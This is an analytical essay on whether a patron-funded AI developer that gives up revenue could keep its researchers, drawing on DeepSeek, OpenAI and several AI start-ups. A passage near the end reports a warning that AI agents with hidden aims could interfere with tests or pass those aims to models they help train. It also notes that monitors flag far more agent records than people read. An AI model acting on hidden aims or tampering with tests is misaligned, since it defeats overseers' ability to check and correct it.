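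The list of people who worked on DeepSeek's V4 marked 10 of 270, or 3.7%, as having left. One of the ten, Ruan Chong, had left in early 2025, so the departures were spread over more than a year. The list misses anyone who left before doing any work on V4, and it does not include Luo. Tech Buzz China counted more broadly and found that 25 of the 391 people credited on 27 DeepSeek papers, or 6.4%, had left. Of the 15 people who appeared most often on the papers for the first three generations of models, two had left.

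These rates are low for a company whose rivals were offering its researchers twice their pay or more, although they don't measure the same thing as SignalFire's two-year retention rates. The losses were also more serious than they look as percentages because, as 凤凰网 points out, the people who left for rivals had led work on base models, reasoning, images and reading text from pictures.

DeepSeek may have found it easier to keep its staff than an American developer would. Before 2025, it preferred new graduates and seldom hired experienced people. In an analysis of 172 DeepSeek researchers cited by LabIndex, more than 70% were under 30. They had not given up a large equity grant elsewhere to join, and many had never worked anywhere else. DeepSeek also publishes its methods and gives away its models, so its researchers can build a reputation outside the company. This helps to keep them, but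 it also makes them easier for recruiters to identify.

### Options without a price

DeepSeek gave its staff stock options from early on, but nobody outside the company had ever paid for a share. An industry insider cited in *DeepSeek's Reported Door Opening for Outside Investors* (Liu, 2026) said the options' value therefore depended entirely on the company's own valuation.

Suppose a researcher held options on 0.01% of DeepSeek. In April 2026, press reports valued the company at a little over $10 billion, making her stake worth about $1 million before she paid the exercise price. In June, investors valued it at more than $50 billion, which made the same stake worth more than $5 million. Before anyone had bought shares, she couldn't tell which figure was closer to the company's real value, and she couldn't sell at either price.

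This mattered less while her friends at other Chinese start-ups were in the same position. Then Zhipu and MiniMax, two of DeepSeek's competitors, listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, and their shares rose steeply. Zhipu had about a thousand employees and was at one point worth more than HK$1 trillion. Moonshot and StepFun were also preparing to list. According to LabIndex, DeepSeek's staff began to ask what their own options were worth, though the options hadn't changed. A patron who matches salaries can still lose researchers, because they compare their pay with what their peers have made.

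Zhipu's shares fell by 84% between their June peak and 20 October. If a DeepSeek researcher had moved there at the peak for its shares, those shares would have lost most of their value.

### The fundraising of 2026

Liang raised money for DeepSeek twice in 2026. The first round closed on 16 June and brought in slightly more than 50 billion yuan, or $7.4 billion. Reports have also given $7.4 billion for the second round, but that was the amount DeepSeek was aiming for in July, according to The Information. The round grew and closed on 22 October at about 100 billion yuan, or $15 billion, as TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly raises $15 billion ahead of potential Shanghai IPO* (2026) also reports.

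Liang himself contributed about 20 billion yuan of the first round. Jiang (2026) explains in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* that leading the round helped him keep control. Most outside investors had to put their money into a partnership that he manages and agree not to sell for five years. Huxiu calculates that he still held more than 75% of the company afterwards.

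At the same time, DeepSeek created a new pool of staff options equal to 5% of the company and worth about 17.5 billion yuan ($2.6 billion) at the price investors paid. Divided evenly among everyone credited in the V4 report, that would be about $8 million per person, less the exercise price. Some of the pool is presumably for people DeepSeek has yet to hire. Liang reportedly told investors that the funding had largely removed the risk of losing staff, because people had received quite a lot of options.

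He also made investors agree not to recruit DeepSeek's employees or fund competing companies those employees might start, according to Tech Buzz China. The largest outside investor was Tencent, which had already hired Wang. Alibaba and ByteDance, which hired Guo, did not invest, so the condition does not bind them. An American developer would have to be careful about copying this, because in 2010 the US Justice Department made Google, Apple and several others drop agreements not to approach each other's staff. A court might be more lenient, though, if the promise is part of an investment.

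Liang's remark about the risk of losing staff was too optimistic. DeepSeek's next report, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (September 2026), credits about 465 people in research and engineering, nine of whom had left. Seven of the nine were among the 260 people listed as current staff in the V4 report in April. That is a loss of 2.7%, or about 7% a year at the same pace, compared with about 3% a year for the earlier ten departures. Seven people are too few to show that departures sped up, and some may have left before the round closed. Several other people named in April are missing from the September list, and they may also have left or may have worked on something else. There is still no evidence here that putting a price on the options reduced departures. DeepSeek was evidently able to hire, since the list grew by more than 70% in under five months.

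### Whether the money was for staff or for chips

The Information gives a different reason for the fundraising. Three people familiar with Liang's thinking told its reporters that it was prompted by Mythos, a model Anthropic previewed in April 2026 with a warning that it could find and exploit software flaws. The Next Web's *DeepSeek’s $7.4bn raise is one symptom of China’s AI cash surge* (2026) adds that Liang concluded he would need far more data and compute to match Mythos. If so, DeepSeek's patron had run short of money for chips, and the company's history is weaker evidence of whether a patron can keep researchers.

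The order of events suggests that Liang had both reasons. LabIndex's account dates from about March, before the Mythos preview, and already describes him trying to establish a valuation to reassure his staff. The first plan reported in the press, on 17 April, was to raise at least $300 million. That is no more than DeepSeek spends in a year, so it would have added little to its compute, but it was enough to set a market price for the options. By June the sum had grown about 25 times, to $7.4 billion. The options alone can't explain that increase, because a much smaller sum would have been enough to value them.

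DeepSeek's spending plans also suggest that it needed money for compute. Huxiu reports that DeepSeek wants at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips for a data centre in Inner Mongolia, at more than 250,000 yuan each. The chips alone would cost at least 40 billion yuan, nearly four-fifths of the first round, whereas the option pool used no cash. Liang warned that DeepSeek could lose momentum without funds "to retain top talent and expand its computing infrastructure", according to a Wall Street Journal report that Live in the Future quotes.

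Liang therefore seems to have decided to sell shares because he needed to keep staff, and he sold so many because he needed compute. If he had already had the compute, he would probably still have wanted outside investors to set a price for the options, but a small round would have been enough for that.

He might also have done without investors. He put in 20 billion yuan, more than the whole option pool was worth, so he could have offered his staff cash instead of options, or promised to buy their shares at a fixed price. Either would have left less money for chips, a tradeoff that a patron who had already paid for the compute would not face.

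### OpenAI as a nonprofit

OpenAI started in December 2015 as a nonprofit with pledges of $1 billion from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and other donors, but it received about $130 million. Its main competitor for researchers was Google, which had bought DeepMind in 2014 and could offer them its own shares.

According to emails released in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Altman warned Musk on the eve of OpenAI's launch that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to the whole team. He proposed raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. He thought the mission motivated them all, but wanted to show that OpenAI would look after them.

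In February 2016 Greg Brockman, another founder, listed OpenAI's pay. The founding team received a salary of $275,000 and a small stake in Y Combinator, the start-up investor that Altman then ran. New recruits were offered $175,000 and a yearly bonus of $125,000, which they could take as stock in Y Combinator or in SpaceX, Musk's rocket company. OpenAI had no shares of its own, so its backers offered shares in their other companies. Musk replied that OpenAI should offer more. A patron today could also offer staff shares in its other companies, which would keep their value even if the developer sold nothing.

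OpenAI's tax filings show that it paid Ilya Sutskever more than $1.9 million in 2016 and Ian Goodfellow, a well-known researcher from Google, more than $800,000 for part of that year. Sutskever told The New York Times that he had turned down offers of several times as much. OpenAI spent about $7 million on its 52 employees in 2016, more than a quarter of it on Sutskever.

OpenAI did not keep everyone. Goodfellow returned to Google after about a year. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member, left in June 2017 to run self-driving research at Tesla, the car company led by Musk, who was OpenAI's largest donor. Liang's condition for investors was meant to prevent this kind of loss. But enough strong people stayed for OpenAI to build GPT-2, one of the best language models of its day, and announce it in February 2019, a month before the nonprofit changed its structure.

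OpenAI's 2019 announcement gave compute and talented people as reasons for creating a company that could issue equity. In the emails, compute matters far more. In late 2018 Musk, who had left the board, told the others that OpenAI needed billions of dollars a year immediately and that even several hundred million would not be enough. Paying around 100 employees an average of $500,000 each would have taken only $50 million a year. OpenAI had managed to hire without equity for three years, at some cost, but donors would not have paid for the computers it wanted. That is evidence against premise 4, though only for a group of about 100 people at a time when rival offers were far smaller than they are now.

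Relying on donors was also a risk for OpenAI in its nonprofit years. In 2017, while the founders were arguing over who would control a planned for-profit company, Musk withheld his donations. Reid Hoffman, another donor, covered salaries and running costs until OpenAI found other money. Without his help, staff could have lost their pay over a dispute that had nothing to do with the quality of their work.

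### Start-ups that raised billions before selling much

Safe Superintelligence is probably the clearest example of a developer without revenue. Sutskever founded it in 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy, and the company said it would sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence. Investors still gave it $3 billion, and by April 2025 they valued it at $32 billion. It had released no model by late 2025, so outsiders can't tell how far it is from the frontier.

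On Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in November 2025, Sutskever argued that his company had more compute for research than its size suggested. He said that rivals with much more money use a large part of their chips to serve customers, and that many of their researchers work on product features. He also said that Meta had tried to buy the company and he had refused. Gross, the chief executive, left for Meta, but Sutskever said nobody else had gone with him. This is a good record for a company that had only about 20 employees early that year, many of whom presumably joined to work with Sutskever.

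Mira Murati's Thinking Machines Lab lost many more of its leaders. It raised $2 billion at a $12 billion valuation in July 2025, before it had a product, and that October it began selling Tinker, a service that lets customers adapt open models. Co-founder Andrew Tulloch left for Meta the same month. In January 2026 two more co-founders, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, returned to OpenAI along with Sam Schoenholz, an early team member. Others followed Tulloch to Meta, and Lilian Weng's departure that summer brought the number of co-founders lost to at least four in less than a year.

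Tulloch and Zoph left the company despite its $12 billion valuation. Both had been there for less than a year, so on ordinary four-year terms each would have given up at least three-quarters of his stake. They may have doubted that their stakes would ever be worth what the valuation implied, since the company had reportedly been seeking money at a valuation of about $50 billion and had not announced a deal. They may also have wanted better models to work with, or disagreed with Murati about how to run the company.

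Thinking Machines lost more people than Safe Superintelligence even though it had begun to earn money and Safe Superintelligence had not, so revenue does not explain the difference. Ben Horowitz, whose venture firm backs both companies, told The Information that they needed compute on a scale that most start-ups don't. Safe Superintelligence was smaller, and its staff had joined knowing that it planned to sell nothing for years. Two companies are too few to show which of these differences mattered.

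David Silver raised $1.1 billion at a $5.1 billion valuation for Ineffable Intelligence, a London start-up trying to build AI that learns mainly from its own trial and error instead of from human writing. The company is too new to have a useful staff record, but its fundraising shows how little investors require before they invest. 凤凰网 reports a more extreme case. Lin Junyang, who had led Alibaba's Qwen models, left Alibaba in March 2026 and within months raised several hundred million dollars at a $2 billion valuation for a company with no revenue, product or announced name.

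### Revenue, investors' hopes and a patron's money

None of these developers earned enough at the time to pay its researchers. DeepSeek and OpenAI relied at first on patrons, and the start-ups relied on investors who expected sales later. DeepSeek also took money from such investors in 2026. Its October round valued it at 500 billion yuan before the new investment, about 74 times its annualised revenue in September, so most of the value of its staff's equity depends on growth that has not happened yet.

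A developer that openly renounced revenue would lose most of those investors. Income from whatever it still sold might pay some salaries but would not make its shares valuable. Some investors might bet that it would change its mind, or that a richer company would pay to license its technology and hire its leading researchers, as Google did with Character.AI. But Liang's experience in 2023 suggests that investors dislike even a limit on their gains. OpenAI did find investors for its capped-profit company in 2019, including Microsoft, which invested $1 billion that July. However, its first investors gave up little potential profit, because the cap still let them make 100 times their money.

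The remaining option is to rely on a patron. DeepSeek's record up to 2025 and OpenAI's up to 2019 show that a patron's money, together with interesting work, can keep a team of about one to three hundred people together well enough to build strong models. Neither developer had renounced commercial success, though. In the transcript of a leaked meeting translated in Momentum Asia's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting*, Liang contrasts DeepSeek with Bell Labs, the research laboratory of the telephone company AT&T, because DeepSeek does have to make money eventually. He said it could support itself by selling access to its models if technical progress stopped. His staff could therefore hope for a large payout one day, but that hope was no longer enough for some of them once rivals' staff began to receive payouts. A developer that had ruled out such a payout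 would have to pay its staff in cash or in shares of something else.

A patron can also change his mind, as Musk did, or run out of money. A patron who wanted to reassure researchers could put several years of their pay into a trust before the developer announced that it was giving up revenue. Staff would then have less reason to leave at the first sign that his funding might end.

All of this evidence comes from developers that became famous, which makes patronage look more effective at keeping staff than it probably is. Suppose 20 rich people had each funded a laboratory like DeepSeek in 2023, and 18 of the laboratories had lost their best researchers within two years and closed. Hardly anyone outside would have heard of those 18, and anyone who studied the other two would conclude that laboratories with patrons keep their staff. Fame can also bias the evidence the other way. Rivals began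 seriously trying to hire DeepSeek's researchers after R1 made the company known worldwide in January 2025, and reporters now cover each departure. An obscure laboratory with the same patron might have kept more of its researchers.

| Developer | Money | Compute | Equity for staff | Distance from the frontier | Staff record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, 2023 to spring 2026 | Liang's hedge fund | limited by export controls | options with no outside price | some months behind | 10 of 270 credited researchers and engineers left, including leaders of four research lines |
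| DeepSeek since June 2026 | investors and Liang | large expansion planned, but chips scarce | priced options, with a new 5% pool | some months behind | at least 7 of 260 left between April and September; fast hiring |
| OpenAI, 2015 to early 2019 | donors | rented, and far less than Google's | none of its own; some stock in backers' companies | behind Google overall, among the best in language by 2019 | lost some well-known people, but grew to about 100 |
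| Safe Superintelligence, to late 2025 | investors | Google's chips | shares valued at $32 billion in total | unknown, as it had released no model | chief executive left for Meta, reportedly alone |
| Thinking Machines Lab, to summer 2026 | investors, with some sales from October 2025 | rented | shares valued at $12 billion in total in July 2025 | no leading model of its own when the first founders left | at least four co-founders left in under a year |
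| Ineffable Intelligence, 2026 | investors | paid for from $1.1 billion raised | shares valued at $5.1 billion in total | unknown | too new to judge |

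## How much a developer loses when researchers leave

According to premise 5, a developer could not stay at the frontier without the people who left. OpenAI's history is a partial test of this. Around the end of 2020 it lost the founders of Anthropic, whose team had led the training of GPT-3. OpenAI nevertheless stayed at the frontier, releasing ChatGPT in 2022 and GPT-4, the strongest model of its day, in March 2023. But Anthropic became its strongest rival. It had trained a model of its own by spring 2022, and by late 2026 investors valued it more highly than OpenAI.

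How much a developer is harmed when researchers leave depends on whether it loses a famous researcher, a working team, or knowledge that its rivals don't yet have. OpenAI could cope with losing researchers because other people there also knew how to train large models.

### Famous names, working teams and what they know

When a famous researcher resigns, a training run that is under way usually continues, because the developer still has the code, the data and the plan. But it loses her later ideas and the recruits who would have come to work with her. Those losses may not show in its models for a year or more, which gives the developer time to find other people with good ideas.

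A training run can stop if the developer loses the team working on it. The team prepares the data, keeps tens of thousands of chips working together, notices when the model has stopped learning properly, and decides whether to go back to an earlier saved version. Suppose a run depends on ten such jobs, and each researcher has a one-in-five chance of leaving. If only one person can do each job, the developer has an 11% chance of still covering all ten. With two people for each job the chance is 66%, and with three it is 92%. A patron could therefore protect a developer by paying for deputies. But this calculation assumes that people leave independently, and deputies would not help if the whole team resigned together.

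A developer can also put some of a team's skill into software. When Meta trained its OPT-175B model in 2021 and 2022, hardware faults forced engineers to restart the run by hand at least 35 times in two months. Meta used about 16 times as many chips to train its largest Llama 3 model, released in 2024. It counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of that training, but only three required much human help.

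Some of a team's value comes from its members having worked together, which a replacement hasn't done. In *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation* (2018), Jaravel, Petkova and Bell compared American inventors whose co-inventor had died young with similar inventors who had not lost a co-inventor. Eight years later, the survivors were earning about 4% less, and their patent output, weighted by citations, was about 15% lower. Early deaths are seldom related to a team's performance, so this is good evidence that losing a collaborator causes harm. It also suggests that the harm is usually moderate, although it doesn't include any further harm from a collaborator joining a competitor.

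A researcher who joins a rival may take valuable methods with her. The developer then loses its head start but usually keeps the methods, because her old colleagues still know them. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists several estimates of how fast training methods improve. By some of these estimates, the compute needed to reach a given capability falls to a third of its previous level each year, and by one it falls to a tenth. At those rates, a six-month lead in methods is equivalent to having 1.7 to 3.2 times the compute. Few researchers know all of a developer's methods, so a rival would need to hire many people to learn everything behind such a lead.

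When a researcher leaves for a rival, a developer that cares about safety could gain or lose. The race speeds up if she shows the rival how to train stronger models, but if she brings a better way of testing them, the developer's work spreads to a company it doesn't control.

### What the law can delay

Methods go out of date quickly, so a developer benefits if a researcher who leaves has to wait even a few months before joining a competitor. British law allows a longer delay than Californian law. British courts will enforce a promise not to work for a competitor if it protects a legitimate interest, such as confidential information, and goes no further than necessary. Google DeepMind's longest non-compete clauses last twelve months, which a judge might find excessive for a junior engineer. Employers can also put people on garden leave, when they are paid during their notice period but do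 no work and may not start another job. Senior contracts often require at least three months' notice.

California voids nearly all non-compete clauses, and most employees there can resign without notice, so a researcher can leave OpenAI on Friday and start at Anthropic on Monday. *AI Spillover is Different* (Wang, Feng and Sun, 2025) cites earlier research that found the ban made information technology workers considerably more mobile. It also cites a finding that executives with non-compete clauses were only about 1.8% less likely to leave in a given year. Among AI researchers too, the clauses may delay the next job more than they prevent resignations.

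Trade secret law applies in both places. A developer can sue someone who takes confidential files or passes on a specific secret method, but former staff may use the general skill they gained at work. Californian courts also won't bar someone from a job merely because she would find it hard not to use what she knows. A researcher who remembers that an approach failed could save her new employer months of work without copying a file, and her old employer would struggle to prove that she had passed on what she remembered.

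Developers can also learn secrets from people they have not yet hired. According to Axios, Apple is suing OpenAI, alleging that OpenAI used Apple's internal codenames to extract confidential information from prospective recruits.

None of these rules makes a researcher keep working. A developer in London may have up to a year before a rival can use a researcher's knowledge, but it loses her work as soon as her leave begins. In California, a researcher may stop working for the developer and take her knowledge to a rival within days.

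### What hiring records show

*Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) studies what companies gain when AI workers move. It uses online career profiles to trace moves between listed companies in the United States, Europe and South-East Asia from 2010 to 2022. It scores companies with PageRank, the method Google first used to rank web pages. A company scores highly if it hires from other high-scoring companies.

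After adjusting for changes in a company's assets and workforce size, its value was about 2.3% higher the year after its score rose by one standard deviation, a common measure of how widely scores vary. With the same adjustments, companies that added AI staff were worth slightly less, so where a company recruited seemed to matter more than how many people it recruited.

Li and colleagues also compared companies that had jumped up the ranking with similar companies that had not. In the years after the jump, those that had jumped were worth roughly 10% more than the others. Their revenue rose as well, but the evidence for higher profits was weak.

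These results don't show that hiring made the companies more valuable. Li and colleagues acknowledge that better business prospects could attract both researchers and investors. This probably happened at Anthropic in 2026. The score also doesn't directly count departures, so a company could lose its best researchers and keep a high score by recruiting well.

Wang and colleagues studied productivity at 3,502 listed American companies from 2010 to 2023. For each company, they looked at the firms it had hired AI staff from and calculated what share of those firms' workers did AI work. Doubling that share was associated with about 0.35% more sales from the same capital, materials and staff. That is a small gain, but AI workers made up only about 0.2% of the people in the data.

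The gains came mainly from hiring people who had worked at companies that ran many experiments or had flat hierarchies. The finding about hierarchies is doubtful because the measure of flatness may largely reflect company size. Wang and colleagues divided a company's staff by its number of management levels, and they counted at most 12 levels. A company with 60,000 employees and 12 levels therefore counts as much flatter than one with 60 employees and three levels.

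Wang and colleagues went further than Li and colleagues in trying to show causation. To isolate the effect of hiring, they used differences in how strictly American states enforce non-compete clauses. These differences affect who can move but should not directly affect how productive the hiring company is. The results pointed in the same direction. But companies that can recruit from California may differ from others in unmeasured ways, and Wang and colleagues write that conclusive causal evidence is hard to obtain.

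Both studies identified AI workers by keywords in their job titles and descriptions, so most of them were probably applying AI at ordinary companies rather than training frontier models. Neither study measured results at OpenAI or Anthropic, which were not publicly traded. Both measured how much the hiring company gained. The old employer may have lost much less than that, because two companies can benefit from the same method at once.

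### Whether compute can replace researchers

If half its researchers left, a developer with fixed compute could give each of the others twice as many chips. How far the extra chips would make up for the missing researchers depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which measures how far a developer shifts from one input to another when their relative prices change. Suppose researchers' pay doubles compared with the price of compute. The developer will use four times as much compute per researcher if σ is 2, but only 1.4 times as much if σ is 0.5. If σ is 0, each researcher needs a fixed amount of compute, so the ratio won't change. Inputs are substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1.

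A standard formula for research effort, giving equal weight to compute (K) and labour (L), is

F = (½K^r + ½L^r)^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ.

If K, L and F all start at 1 and half the researchers leave, L falls to 0.5:

| σ | Research effort with the same compute | Compute needed to restore it |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 73% | 1.6 times as much |
| 1 | 71% | twice as much |
| 0.5 | 67% | no amount is enough |
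| 0 | 50% | no amount is enough |

With compute fixed, the developer keeps between half and three-quarters of its research effort in all four cases. The value of σ matters more to a patron who would buy extra compute to replace the people who left.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimated the σ of 2.58 in the table from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers in that period, and developers used far more of it per person, which looks like strong substitution of compute for researchers.

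But the models also grew. If a useful experiment must be nearly as large as the best model, the price of one experiment rose faster than wages, even though chips became cheaper. When Whitfill and Wu counted experiments of this size instead of raw compute, their estimate of σ fell to −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in their model, but the estimate was statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that researchers and experiments can't replace each other at all.

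The data don't show which estimate is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed that every developer used a third as much compute for research as for training every year, a ratio they took from a report about OpenAI in 2024. The ratio would not matter if it had stayed constant, but nobody outside the developers knows whether it did. The assumption also fixes the number of large experiments a developer could run, so they warn that their lower estimate could be badly wrong.

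Both later worked on the paper by Cunningham and colleagues, which calls their earlier findings inconclusive. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) also calls the evidence mixed, because it is still unclear whether experiments need more compute as the largest models grow.

Even if σ were zero, researchers would not necessarily be the scarce input. Suppose each project needs one researcher and a fixed number of chips, and a developer has 1,000 researchers but only enough chips for 800 projects. It could lose 200 researchers without dropping a project, and if it lost 300 it would have to drop 100 projects, an eighth of the total. Google's researchers had to compete for chips, so some developers may be in this position. But this example assumes researchers are interchangeable, as do both of Whitfill and Wu's estimates. If the people who left had been choosing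 which 800 projects were worth running, the developer's loss would be far larger than these figures.

### How long people will remain the constraint

Compute can replace researchers more directly if AI agents do the research. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) collects the developers' own figures. Claude writes more than 90% of the code that Anthropic adds to its codebase. It led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. OpenAI's research organisation uses 5.7 workdays of agent effort for each human workday. People still set the overall direction and make the most important decisions, such as whether to release a model.

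Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's registration filing as making "closing the loop" the company's core business plan. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses that phrase for a future stage, with no date attached, at which agents could build and train models. Pistillo and colleagues report that frontier developers expect to run research without people in the loop between 2027 and 2028. Companies raising money on such plans have an incentive to be optimistic about them.

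Gary Marcus replied in *No need to panic about Anthropic's new blog* that Anthropic's results showed that AI is good at optimising code, but that building AI that can do anything a person can would require new ideas. However, better code can itself advance research. Whitfill and Wu cite AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind agent that in 2025 found algorithms that cut the training time of language models by 1%.

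AlphaEvolve can try many programs and keep the ones that score best, because a computer does the scoring. Work whose results are expensive to check is harder to automate. Cunningham and colleagues therefore suggest that AI may speed up the design of new model architectures less than tasks such as making models cheaper to run. Pistillo and colleagues report that in one recent Anthropic project, agents designed every experiment and people did little except set the direction.

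Setting the direction takes judgement, and Cunningham and colleagues say human labour could hold back automated research partly because AI agents lack "taste". They estimate that since coding agents appeared, each one-point rise on an index of model capabilities has made AI research about 9% more productive. That gain would have to be at least 15% for progress to keep accelerating without more researchers or compute. The gain per point has been growing and may be close to that threshold, but for now developers still depend on people.

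Automation could make a developer depend less on most of its researchers and more on a few. Suppose a project takes 100 days, of which a senior researcher spends ten choosing what to test and judging the results, and her colleagues spend 90 on the rest. If she leaves and her replacement takes twice as long, the project takes 10% longer, or 110 days. Now suppose agents do the colleagues' 90 days of work in one day. Losing all her colleagues would then barely delay the project, but losing her would lengthen it from 11 days to 21.

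*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) formalizes a similar idea. In its model, research consists of many complementary tasks, some of which only people can do. The share that only people can do shrinks as the technology improves, so even the senior researcher might matter more for a few years and then much less.

Some researchers already expect their bargaining power to shrink. Tara Shulman, a financial adviser to newly rich technology workers, told Axios that engineers with large equity holdings often ask what would happen if their good fortune ended. Researchers' urgency to earn makes it harder for a developer to give up revenue now than in a calmer market. But a researcher who expects only two more years of very high pay might value a patron's promise of five years' salary more than one who expects to be in demand for decades.

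### Whom a safety-first developer would need

A developer that put safety first might choose to automate more slowly than its rivals. Pistillo and colleagues warn that agents with hidden aims could interfere with tests or pass those aims on to the models they help train. They report that Anthropic's automated monitors flag about 100,000 records of agents' work each week, and that people read about 50 of them. At half an hour each, reading all 100,000 would take 50,000 hours a week, or 1,250 people working full time.

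These reviewers would need to understand AI research, but few would need to have led a large training run, and the developer could teach many of them. It could recruit people who had never received an offer from Anthropic or Meta and so had no valuable shares to give up. It would also need fewer people to turn models into products, so losing staff who had come mainly to build products that sell would harm it less than it would harm a commercial rival.

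Researchers who can judge which safety ideas are promising would be harder to replace. Many of them have probably worked in the field for years, and most of their shares may already have vested, so their decision to stay or leave would depend more on the work than a recent recruit's would. They could also afford to retire, however.

The people who can lead a large training run would be the hardest to keep. A developer that wanted to study frontier models would need them as much as its rivals do, and rivals can offer them some of the largest equity grants. If most of them left at once, the developer could be unable to train its next model on time, even with all the compute it wanted.
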